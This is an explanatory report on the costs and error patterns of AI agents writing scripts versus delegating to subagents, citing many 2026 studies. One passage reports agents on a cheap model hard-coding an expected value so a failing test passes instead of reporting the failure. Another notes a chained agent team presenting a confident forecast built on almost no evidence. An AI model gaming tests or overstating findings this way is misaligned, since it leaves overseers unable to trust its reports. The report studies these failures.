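Silent failures are worse, because nothing triggers the fallback. Another of Amazon's data sources switched from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A tool that looked for values above 50 would have kept running and never found one. An agent reviewing the logs noticed the change. In a third case, the written procedure referred to events in progress, but the data source counted all events so far. The tool had passed its tests before release, and the reviewing agent suspected a problem only because the live tool returned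 "yes" so often.

The arithmetic check in the invoice program would detect when a supplier started printing its total before tax. It would miss a supplier's switch from pounds to euros, because the figures would still add up. The agent could compare each month's totals with the supplier's previous ones, but a change of currency might look like ordinary variation in orders.

Rare cases cause trouble because the examples may not include any. In the invoice job, for example, a credit note could cause an error because its total is negative. Four Amazon checks accounted for most of the remaining failures, and three of them involved oddities such as negative denominators. Neither the procedure nor the training cases covered these oddities, so the rounds of repair could not fix the errors they caused. In a further test with a stronger model, adding examples of the oddities raised the success rate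 from 94.5% to 96.6%. Most of the failures that were left came from a check whose procedure did not make clear which period to average over. After the researchers clarified that procedure, the rate reached 99.9%.

Libraries also deteriorate without maintenance. *SkillOps* (2026) calls the accumulated defects "skill technical debt" and describes software that finds and repairs them before agents use the library. The software helped agents that rely heavily on retrieving saved procedures, but for others it made no difference or interfered with their own repairs. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that in a library that only grows, a harmful tool can survive because it is useful. Tools that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. An invoice reader and a payment tool might each pass review, but an agent that connected them could pay a forged invoice before anyone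 read it.

Some tasks have no rule to encode. Whether a company owes the full amount on a disputed invoice may depend on what the supplier promised, how good the work was and what a manager agreed to on the phone. An agent that writes a script to handle letters about these disputes will probably end up with a long list of special cases that fits the letters it has read and fails on the next one. If every new letter requires a new rule, the agent should stop adding rules and send those letters to a model, a subagent or a person.

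## What each choice costs and which tasks divide well

When an agent writes a script, most of the work comes before it processes the first item, while delegating takes about the same amount of work for every item. The number of items therefore largely determines which option takes less work. The choice also depends on how long each run lasts, because a model rereads its whole context at every step, and on whether the task splits into largely independent parts.

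### The break-even point

Let *F* be the fixed cost of writing and testing a script, *s* the cost of running it on one item, and *a* the cost of having a subagent handle one item. For *n* items, the script costs *F* + *sn* and the subagents cost *an*. The script is cheaper when *F* + *sn* < *an*, which rearranges to:

*n* > *F* / (*a* − *s*)

This holds only if *a* is larger than *s*. If a subagent cost no more per item than the script, using the script would never make up for the cost of building it.

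Suppose, using invented figures, that the invoice agent spends $4 on tokens to write and test its script. The script then costs $0.001 per invoice, while a subagent would cost $0.05. The script saves $0.049 per invoice, so it is cheaper overall for 82 invoices or more. For 2,000 invoices, the script costs $6 in total and subagents cost $100.

The script will fail on some invoices. If a tenth of the 2,000 also need a model, at $0.05 each, the total rises from $6 to $16. If the 300 free-text invoices in the example folder need one, it rises to $21. When a share *q* of the items also needs a model, the break-even point becomes *F* / ((1 − *q*)*a* − *s*). For a tenth, that is 91 invoices instead of 82. At these prices, the script can save money on a large enough folder unless it fails on about 98% or more of the invoices. It is therefore worth trying a script on a fairly messy folder, provided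 that the script flags the invoices it can't read.

### Review, maintenance and mistakes

People's time can easily cost more than the tokens. Suppose a programmer who costs the company $60 an hour spends half an hour reading the script. *F* rises from $4 to $34, and the break-even point from 82 invoices to 694. The script is still worthwhile for 2,000 invoices but not for 500.

Maintenance costs recur. If suppliers' new layouts require $20 of repairs a month, the script must process at least 409 invoices a month to cover them. A company with 2,000 invoices a month would save $98 in running costs, or $78 after repairs. A company with 300 would save only $14.70, less than the repairs cost, so it would lose money however long it kept the script.

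Checking the results may cost more than producing them by either method. An accountant on the same pay who needs thirty seconds to check a total costs $0.50 per invoice, ten times as much as the subagent. Checking all 2,000 would cost $1,000 with either method, so the difference between $6 for the script and $100 for the subagents would hardly matter. The method that needs fewer checks may then be cheaper. If the accountant checks 2% of the script's totals but 5% of the subagents', because the script at least treats each format consistently, the script saves another $30.

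The same problem arises when a model does the checking. Nitish Mane, a software engineer, calls it the "verification tax". In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (2026), he points out that if an expensive model reviews a cheap one's work by rereading everything the cheap one read, the company has moved the tokens instead of removing them. He advises giving the reviewer only the change and the specification. But he found that some review is necessary. He set a task on which an honest agent would have reported a failing test, and in 10 of 13 configurations an agent running on a cheap local model wrote the expected value into the code to make the test pass.

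Small differences in accuracy can also outweigh large differences in price. Suppose, as before, that a script makes three or four more mistakes than subagents on the 1,700 regular invoices. The script costs $5.70 before any review and the subagents cost $85, so the subagents are cheaper overall if each mistake costs more than about $23 to fix. A company that pays late fees or has to recover overpayments could plausibly spend more than that per mistake.

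### Measured break-even points

*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to three kinds of request in AppWorld, the simulation of nine everyday apps. An agent carried out 14 to 17 versions of each request. A second agent read the traces and wrote a workflow, mostly in ordinary code, with a model answering a narrow question where necessary. The researchers then ran the workflow and the original agent on ten new versions with different data.

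| Request | Cost to build | Agent, per run | Workflow, per run | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow popular artists in a genre | $0.110 | $0.00225 | $0.00002 | 50 runs |
| Move an alarm and disable the rest | $0.063 | $0.00157 | $0.00003 | 41 runs |
| Remove songs by release date | $0.126 | $0.00411 | $0 | 31 runs |

The workflows completed all 30 new tasks and the agent completed 29. A typical workflow run took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 for the agent. Nearly all the saving came from removing the agent's loop. When a large general model answered the remaining questions instead of a small specialised one, the workflows cost seven times as much, but still only a twentieth as much as the agent.

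The building costs include the recorded runs. If the agent had to do those tasks anyway, only the cost of writing the workflow counts, and the break-even points fall to 32, 27 and 13 runs. But the figures exclude human review. At $60 an hour, one minute of reading the artist workflow costs more than 400 runs of the agent. The new tasks also used the same wording as the recorded ones, so a user who phrased a request differently might need a better workflow.

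*Compiled AI* (2026) reports that, on a test of function calling, generating the code took 9,600 tokens and having a model do the job directly took 552 tokens each time, so the code broke even after about 17 uses. A subagent uses many more tokens than a direct model call. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) puts work that subagents reason through at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens a run, compared with 1,000 to 5,000 for fixed steps with occasional model calls. If those ranges applied to the same job, a script that took 9,600 tokens to write would save at least that many the first time it replaced a subagent.

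### Why long runs are expensive

The number of tokens a subagent processes depends heavily on how many steps it takes. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness sends it the whole context at every step. If each step adds *c* tokens, the second step rereads *c* tokens, the third 2*c*, and step *T* rereads (*T* − 1)*c*. Over the whole run, the model rereads *cT*(*T* − 1)/2 tokens. A run with twice as many steps therefore rereads roughly four times as many tokens.

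A 40-step run that adds 1,000 tokens per step produces only 40,000 tokens, but the model rereads 780,000. If two agents do 20 steps each instead, each rereads 190,000 tokens, or 380,000 together. If the first agent sends the second a 1,000-token message, the second rereads it at each of its 20 steps, which adds 20,000. The total is about 400,000, just over half the single agent's total.

This is the best efficiency argument for subagents. It applies even if the subagent uses the same model and takes the same steps the first agent would have taken. But the comparison is with doing the work step by step. If the first agent could replace its last 20 steps with three (writing a script, running it and reading the result), it would reread 253,000 tokens in all and need no subagent.

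*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in more than 18,000 traces from people using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in thousands of benchmark runs. Costs often grew with the square of the number of tool calls. In the longest runs, rereading existing context accounted for up to 73% of total cost.

### Caching and repeated searches

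That 73% already includes the discount for prompt caching, in which the provider stores the part of the context it has already processed and charges less to read it again. Park and colleagues paid $4.40 per million tokens for new input to Claude Opus 5.5 but $0.22 for cached input. At those prices, rereading 780,000 tokens costs $3.43 without caching and $0.17 with it. Dividing the run between two agents saves $1.67 without caching, but only about 8 cents with it.

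Subagents also benefit less from the cache. *Spine* (2026) explains that ordinary caching works only when two contexts begin with the same text, so agents with different instructions must process a shared file separately. In the 40-step example, a second agent would use up the whole 8 cents by opening about 8,000 tokens of files that the first had already read.

Subagents may also take extra steps to find out what the first agent already knew. If the second agent needed 34 steps instead of 20, the two agents together would reread more text than a single agent doing the whole job. In practice, only ten extra steps are enough to cancel the saving, because every call also includes the harness's instructions and tool descriptions, which Park and colleagues measured at about 12,800 tokens for Claude Code.

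Agents repeat each other's searches. In Park and colleagues' document retrieval tests, 42% of directory listings repeated one that another session had already made. GitHub found that subagents in its Copilot coding tool sometimes searched a project for information the main agent already had. After GitHub made Copilot delegate more selectively, tool failures per session fell by 23%, with no loss of quality.

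To estimate how much separate contexts could save, Park and colleagues had a model label which earlier steps each step depended on, then recalculated the cost as if each independent subtask had included only the history it needed. Input tokens would have fallen by 8% in the shortest runs and 33% in the longest, and cost by 2% to 30%. These estimates leave out the cost of starting subagents.

An agent can also remove old context without delegating. Park and colleagues built software that deletes material a single agent is unlikely to need again and replaces finished subtasks with short summaries. These changes, along with faster file search and fewer separate tool calls, reduced costs by 23% on average and accuracy by about 3%. So a long context is a reason to delegate only if trimming it this way would work less well.

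### Bridge edges

Dividing the 40-step run worked because the second half needed only one message from the first. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines such dividing points mathematically and tests whether subagents help more on tasks that have them.

They represent a run as a graph in which each point is a step, consisting of what the agent saw and what it did. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if the later action depends on the earlier step, meaning that deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would lower the later action's expected value by more than a set threshold. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected pieces.

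Suppose the invoice agent saves its spreadsheet of totals, then opens it and draws a chart of spending by supplier. If the chart requires nothing else from the earlier work, the arrow from saving the spreadsheet to opening it is a bridge edge, and a subagent could draw the chart from the spreadsheet alone. If the chart also depends on something the agent learned about credit notes, a second arrow connects the two parts and neither arrow is a bridge edge.

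Yuan and colleagues prove that dividing a run at a bridge edge never raises the total cost of rereading in their model. They give each step a cost for staying in the context and count it again at every later step in the same subtask. If a result crosses a bridge edge, they count its cost from the step that first needs it until the subtask ends. In the undivided run, the later steps reread all the work before them. After the division, they reread only the one result that crossed the bridge edge, for at most as many steps as before. Repeating the argument extends the proof to any number of bridge edges.

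The lemma depends on strong assumptions. Someone must know the whole run in advance and divide it correctly, every step must contribute to a later one, and the harness must never clear or compress the context. The subagents must take the same steps a single agent would have taken, and the calculation excludes the overhead of starting them and writing their instructions. These assumptions fail if a subagent has to rediscover something. The lemma also covers only context use, so a division that saves tokens could still make the answer worse.

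A working agent has to predict the bridge edges before it reaches them. SAIGE, a method from Yuan and colleagues, looks for a step with only one apparent later use. If the link to that use looks like a bridge edge in the run so far, SAIGE starts a subagent for what follows. Each agent saves its results, and others retrieve them when needed instead of receiving everything at the start.

The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and three existing multi-agent methods, using two models and four benchmarks. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of hard command-line tasks, and NL2Repo involves building a whole Python library from a written specification. Deep Research Bench II involves writing research reports, and AgentIF-OneDay consists of everyday assignments with detailed instructions. The multi-agent methods could use up to four agents, and subagents could not start their own subagents. The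 table gives scores out of 100, with total input tokens (in millions) in brackets.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 (475) | 67.5–71.5 (533–621) | 75.5 (501) |
| Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 (813) | 69.1–73.1 (990–1,165) | 75.1 (922) |
| NL2Repo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 (1,408) | 41.0–47.4 (1,380–1,562) | 49.2 (1,282) |
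| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 (1,953) | 45.4–52.3 (2,141–2,362) | 53.3 (2,088) |
| Deep Research, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 (2,805) | 48.4–54.4 (3,240–3,895) | 55.2 (2,745) |
| Deep Research, GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 (3,023) | 50.9–54.2 (3,250–3,672) | 55.7 (2,891) |
| AgentIF-OneDay, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 (189) | 52.7–65.9 (218–233) | 71.8 (185) |
| AgentIF-OneDay, GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 (236) | 62.8–67.2 (242–258) | 74.4 (224) |

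On the command-line and programming tasks, the existing methods all scored below the single agent, and SAIGE roughly matched it. On everyday assignments, SAIGE scored 12 to 18 points higher than the single agent. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to task structure, since steps in programming often depend on results from much earlier, while steps in everyday assignments depend mostly on the step just before. They illustrate this with only one run of each kind, so the explanation is less well supported than the scores.

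A method that misses a dependency can leave an agent without information it needs. In one failed attempt to build the game Doom for a simulated processor, the right build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout. The build agent didn't have the layout and kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while the testing agent kept rebuilding the program and waiting for it to work.

SAIGE used slightly fewer input tokens than the single agent on research tasks, but nearly three times as many output tokens. Output tokens commonly cost about five times as much as new input and far more than cached input, so the research runs probably cost more with SAIGE.

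Adding agents did not reliably improve scores. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the everyday assignments, SAIGE's score rose from 62.5 with a limit of two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six, while input tokens nearly doubled from 185 million to 352 million. Letting subagents start their own subagents lowered the four-agent score to 66.4, and a third level lowered it to 63.2. On the research tasks, the score fell from 55.2 with four agents to 53.7 with six, and input tokens more than doubled. The best limit for the everyday assignments, four agents, fits how they divide: they had an average of 2.82 bridge edges and so split into about four parts.

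Runs also tended to score higher relative to the tokens they used when the predicted bridge edges were real, and finding every bridge edge mattered less. So an agent that is unsure whether two parts are separate should probably keep them together, although a trained orchestrator might predict bridge edges better.

Every method Yuan and colleagues compared ran on Codex, so the single agent could write and run scripts whenever it chose. They didn't compare subagents with scripts directly, and a task that divides well among subagents may suit a script even better. The regular invoices don't depend on one another, so 1,700 subagents could take one each, but a simple loop could also process them. Separate parts make delegation less risky, but not necessary unless each part also needs judgement.

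### Independent searches and shared programs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a task that combines the two. The company asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and the agents could coordinate on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code.

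Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw. The independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the 266 were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within it, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so running both found more than running either alone. Coordination seems to have helped mainly by letting agents choose where to look, build tools and specialise. If one agent missed a flaw, the others could still do their work.

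A game is harder to divide. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. One prompt let the agents organise themselves, one assigned types of team and one put a single agent in charge. All three led to bad games, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. No agent built the game alone for comparison, so the games may have been bad because of the models' taste rather than the division of labour.

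How the agents handled shared code is better evidence. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them into the shared program, often because the changes conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while also sharing a lot of code.

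Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, compared single agents with subagents on building programs. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but often because they did more checking. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to rebuild a database tool and could run the original to see how it behaved. It passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. It passed 75% alone when two extra sentences of instruction told it to try out the original thoroughly before writing code and to check its work against the results. The later GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. Lyu and colleagues also found that restarting a single agent with an empty context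 helped it make faster early progress on long tasks. An agent may therefore get much of the benefit of delegation by checking more or restarting with an empty context.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 354 tasks with and without subagents. Average token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with subagents. On a benchmark of single bug fixes, Claude Code's success rate fell from 83% to 59% when it could use subagents, while Codex stayed at 71%. On 26 NL2Repo tasks, Codex improved from 35% to 58%, but Kimi Code fell from 58% to 46%. In one run with a 40-minute limit, Kimi Code split 22 program commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. Time ran out before it could combine their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

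How an agent divides the work can matter as much as whether it delegates. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents worked on improving a server that runs AI models, and requiring them to use at least five subagent tasks cost 1.6 to 1.8 times as much as having them work alone. GPT-6.1 Sol earned its income by rebuilding the server's engine when it worked alone, but when it had to delegate, it kept the original design and assigned its subagents small patches.

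Models also delegate when they have little reason to. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89% of its runs in one harness, an average of 4.9 per task. Its scores there differed by less than a point from its scores in a simpler harness, and the researchers attributed heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better results. An agent's willingness to delegate is therefore poor evidence that a task requires it.

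### Delegating to a cheaper model

So far, the subagents have mostly run on models about as expensive as the main agent's. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested a harness in which an expensive model leads the work and gives narrow subtasks to small models that can run on the user's own computer. In programming tasks, the subagents find relevant code, reproduce bugs and run tests, while the main agent makes the changes and decides which of their findings to accept.

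Adding a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, cut the cost of the main model, GPT-6.1 Sol, by 67% on 50 long programming tasks, from $2.11 to $0.70 per task. Including the market price of running the small model, the total was $0.81 per task, or 38% of the original cost. The main model completed 29 of the tasks with or without the small model. On 694 search questions, the main model's cost fell by 59%, and it answered 663 correctly either way.

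In the original setup, GPT-6.1 Sol already started subagents on 98% of the programming tasks, and these ran on the same expensive model. Gu and Lin therefore show how much an agent can save by delegating more cheaply, not how delegating compares with working alone. About three fifths of the saving came from a short instruction for the main agent to delegate investigation and testing, ask for reports of at most 150 words, keep no separate task list and check any fact that its changes depended on. With this instruction and no small model, the cost fell to 60% of the original. Without the instruction, an even smaller model with two billion parameters cut the cost by half but reduced completed tasks from 29 to 22.

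Delegation saved more on tasks with more routine work. It cut GPT-6.1 Sol's cost by about 75% on tasks where the model would have made more than 200 calls working alone. On tasks where it would have made fewer than 25, the cut was only about 40%, and 11% of those tasks became more expensive. Claude Opus 5.5, which plans more before it acts, saved only 31%. Delegation also lengthened a typical task from 25 minutes to 38.

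*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit on what cheap models can do. Teams running entirely on a strong model beat a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. A strong lead agent with cheap subagents for planning achieved 47.5% of that improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the cheap subagents wrote the code instead, the team did worse than the strong agent alone and still cost more. In these tasks, planning meant trying out an existing program to learn how it behaved. On another benchmark, which supplied an outline of the code, subagents were most useful for writing the code.

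These results weaken any general preference against delegation based on the rule of using no more agency than a task needs. No fixed script can investigate an unfamiliar program the way Gu and Lin's subagents do, so the realistic alternative is to have an expensive model do the searching. An agent following the rule could justify delegating by recording that the search was long, that a small model could do it, and that it would check the findings before relying on them. A person could verify each of these reasons in the trace. The subagents also wrote about four files per task, nearly all throwaway scripts, so delegating a job often involves writing code for it too.

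Cheap subagents also make scripts harder to justify on cost alone. If a small model could read an invoice for $0.005 instead of $0.05, the $4 script would need 1,000 invoices to pay for itself instead of 82, and it would save only $4 on 2,000 invoices. Including half an hour of a programmer's time would raise the break-even point to 8,500 invoices. Below that, a company would need another reason to build the script, such as fewer mistakes or totals that an accountant could check more easily.

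## How errors arise and spread

A subagent usually takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. If a run has 20 dependent steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With 69 steps, the chance falls to just below 50%.

### When small error rates compound

This calculation assumes that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. But steps often share a cause of failure. If an agent takes 03/04 to mean the third of April when the supplier meant the fourth of March, every later step that uses the date will be wrong too. At the same failure rate per step, more runs finish without any failures when failures occur together. If each of 20 steps succeeds in 99% of runs, the share of runs in which all 20 succeed can range from 80%, when no run has more than one failure, to 99%, when all the failures fall in the same runs.

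The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If a check after each step catches four out of five errors and the agent fixes them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a correct run rises to 96%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the multiplication only as a baseline. In its model of a long run, success depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers.

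Agents may not recover from errors very often. The same paper reports that when SWE-agent, an early coding agent, ran on GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may reflect harder edits, which are more likely to fail in the first place. In another 1,794 runs by coding agents, failures tended to begin early but not show up until late, so an agent could do a lot of work on top of a mistake.

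In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord used data on success rates to suggest that agents might face a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Later analyses fitted the curve *S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *S* is the chance of success on a task of length *t* and *s* sets the time scale. A κ of 1 means constant risk, and the estimates for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. With a κ of 0.7, the agent in the example would complete 32% of two-hour tasks instead of 25%.

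That still doesn't prove that an agent gets safer as it works, because some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% risk. Each task's risk stays the same, but the average risk among runs still going falls from 5.5% at the first step to 2.2% at the 21st, because most of the riskier runs have failed by then. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It says long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and finds no reliable way to predict which.

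Code that adds up a column correctly will do so again on the next invoice, so a script with 20 operations doesn't carry a 1% risk at each of them. Its success depends mostly on whether whoever wrote it foresaw that kind of invoice. Errors can compound while an agent is writing the script, just as they can each time a subagent processes an invoice, but the agent writes the script only once and can test it before using it on the whole folder.

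### Sixty wrong totals

Suppose the script misreads one supplier's format and gets all 60 of that supplier's invoices wrong, or that subagents do the whole job and get 3% wrong at random, also 60 of the 2,000. Either way, an accountant who checks a random sample of 100 will find three errors on average, and at least one about 95% of the time.

The remaining errors are much easier to fix with the script. Its errors in the sample all come from one supplier, so the cause is fairly obvious. The agent corrects that supplier's row in the table and reruns the script, which fixes all 60. With subagents, correcting the three errors in the sample leaves about 57 others scattered among the 1,900 invoices that nobody has checked. Checking those invoices at thirty seconds each would take an accountant nearly 16 hours and cost $950.

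It would be cheaper to have a second set of subagents read every invoice, for another $100, and compare the two sets of totals. If the two sets of subagents make mistakes independently, their totals will disagree on about 116 invoices, which an accountant can check for $58. Both will be wrong on only about two invoices. But if the model tends to overlook deposits, both sets will report the same wrong amount and the comparison won't reveal the error.

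Subagents' mistakes are probably less random than the example assumes. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues from a preliminary study that failures within a fixed multi-agent system often fall into a limited number of recurring types. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that each model had characteristic ways of failing. If most of the 60 errors involved deposits, the orchestrator could add a sentence about deposits to the subagents' instructions. The accountant would then have to check a new sample, because a subagent might not follow the new instruction. *MAESTRO* also found that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal, so subagents, like scripts, can make mistakes without reporting an error.

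A script's errors are also easier to check for because they are consistent. If the script misreads an invoice format, testing a few invoices in that format will usually reveal it, but no equivalent test works for errors that really are random.

On the other hand, consistent errors add up. If the script makes each of the 60 totals £100 too low, the company's accounts are out by £6,000. If the subagents instead get each total wrong by £100, with each error equally likely to be too high or too low, the errors would mostly cancel and typically leave the accounts out by less than £800. For a company that only wants an estimate of its annual spending, the subagents' errors do less harm.

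### Knight Capital

A script can also repeat a mistake faster than anyone can react. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, a program at the American stockbroker Knight Capital was processing 212 small customer orders on August 1, 2012, when it sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes. The result was more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

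Knight Capital's program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* that Knight had changed the code, but a technician failed to copy the new version to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old version had a feature that stopped it from sending more orders once it had bought or sold enough, but Knight had moved that feature and never retested the code.

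Knight Capital ended up with "several billion dollars" in unwanted positions, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule. The commission (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed its existing controls.

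An agent that filled the 212 orders one at a time, reading the result of each trade, might well have noticed that the first order was already full, but it would have been far too slow for the job. A separate program that blocked any orders beyond a preset limit, which is itself a simple tool, would have been a more practical safeguard. Knight's system was much bigger than a one-off script, and people caused the failure by installing it badly, so the case is weak evidence about how often short scripts fail. It better shows what happens when a program acts on the outside world and nothing else limits it. A script that paid the invoices would need a cap on the number and size of its payments, enforced outside the script.

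### Five ways to arrange agents

When agents work together, one agent's mistake can affect the others' work, and the team's arrangement may determine whether anyone catches it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and one of five arrangements. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and even the strongest, such as GPT-5, are now well behind the best available. All the arrangements had the same tools and task prompts and a matched computing budget.

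| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the system joins their results without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate over several rounds | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
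| Hybrid | As centralised, but subagents can also message one another | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Trace-level amplification is an estimate of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces, with the single agent set at 1. The independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, or 1.18 times as often, so the 17-fold amplification is not a ratio of wrong answers. With an orchestrator checking the work, the failure rate was 53.7%, almost the same as the single agent's.

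The measures differ because wasted work and wrong answers don't always go together. A team might search the same files six times because of one agent's mistake and still answer correctly. Or it might copy a wrong number into an otherwise correct calculation, which uses few extra tokens but ruins the result.

The figure of 17.2 for independent agents is also odd, because those agents never exchanged messages. One agent's mistake could reach the combined answer but could not mislead another agent. The combining step did not compare the agents' answers or take a vote, so much of the difference between 17.2 and the orchestrator's 4.4 may reflect the lack of any check. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a simple script that compared the answers would have done as well as an orchestrator.

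Results varied far more between tasks than between arrangements:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
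| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and −70.0% means a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. In the financial tasks, one subagent could read company filings while others studied the news and the business. In PlanCraft, each move depends on the last, so the tasks have few places to divide them. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

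Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model with 20 terms to predict performance. It explained 37% of the variation in configurations they had not used to fit it, or 41% with a measure of each language model's ability based on the same benchmarks. A statistical model that used only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added little. Trace-level amplification had no detectable effect of its own (*p* = 0.66). It was linked to worse results mainly on tasks that a single agent already did well.

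The paper's main practical rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of tasks. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call it their most robust finding. In their strictest test, which accounts for there being only six benchmarks, the significant term shows only that teams do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The term for whether extra agents help less on such tasks has a *p*-value of 0.105. WorkBench is also a partial exception to the rule, because a team did slightly better there than a single agent that completed 63% of tasks.

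The statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting. But it wrongly predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for each of three newer language models. With both of the newer Gemini models, even the independent agents beat the single agent. An agent could reasonably use the 45% rule as a reason to try working alone first, but not to rule out a team.

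### Kinds of failure in teams

Later researchers most often start from the classification of these failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes 14 kinds in three groups. Cemri, Pan and colleagues derived it from a close reading of 150 traces, then assembled more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven systems. In the invoice job, a system design failure might be an orchestrator that never tells its subagents how to record credit notes. A misalignment between agents might be one subagent reporting totals before tax while another assumes they include tax. A verification failure would be accepting the finished spreadsheet without checking the credit notes or the totals.

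Cemri and colleagues studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their figures for how often each failure occurred are now mostly of historical interest. Their 14 failure categories have lasted better. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes software that derives a new list of failures from each system's own traces, because a general list can't include every system's particular tools and roles. The original 14 categories remained a strong baseline in its experiments. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of them, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, do not arise when each agent has its own private context. Other failures become more acute in that setting, and some new ones appear.

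*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of agents that produced a confident forecast from almost no evidence. The later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial. A chain of scripts can also pass on an empty result, but an agent can rewrite it as a fluent paragraph that looks like a finding.

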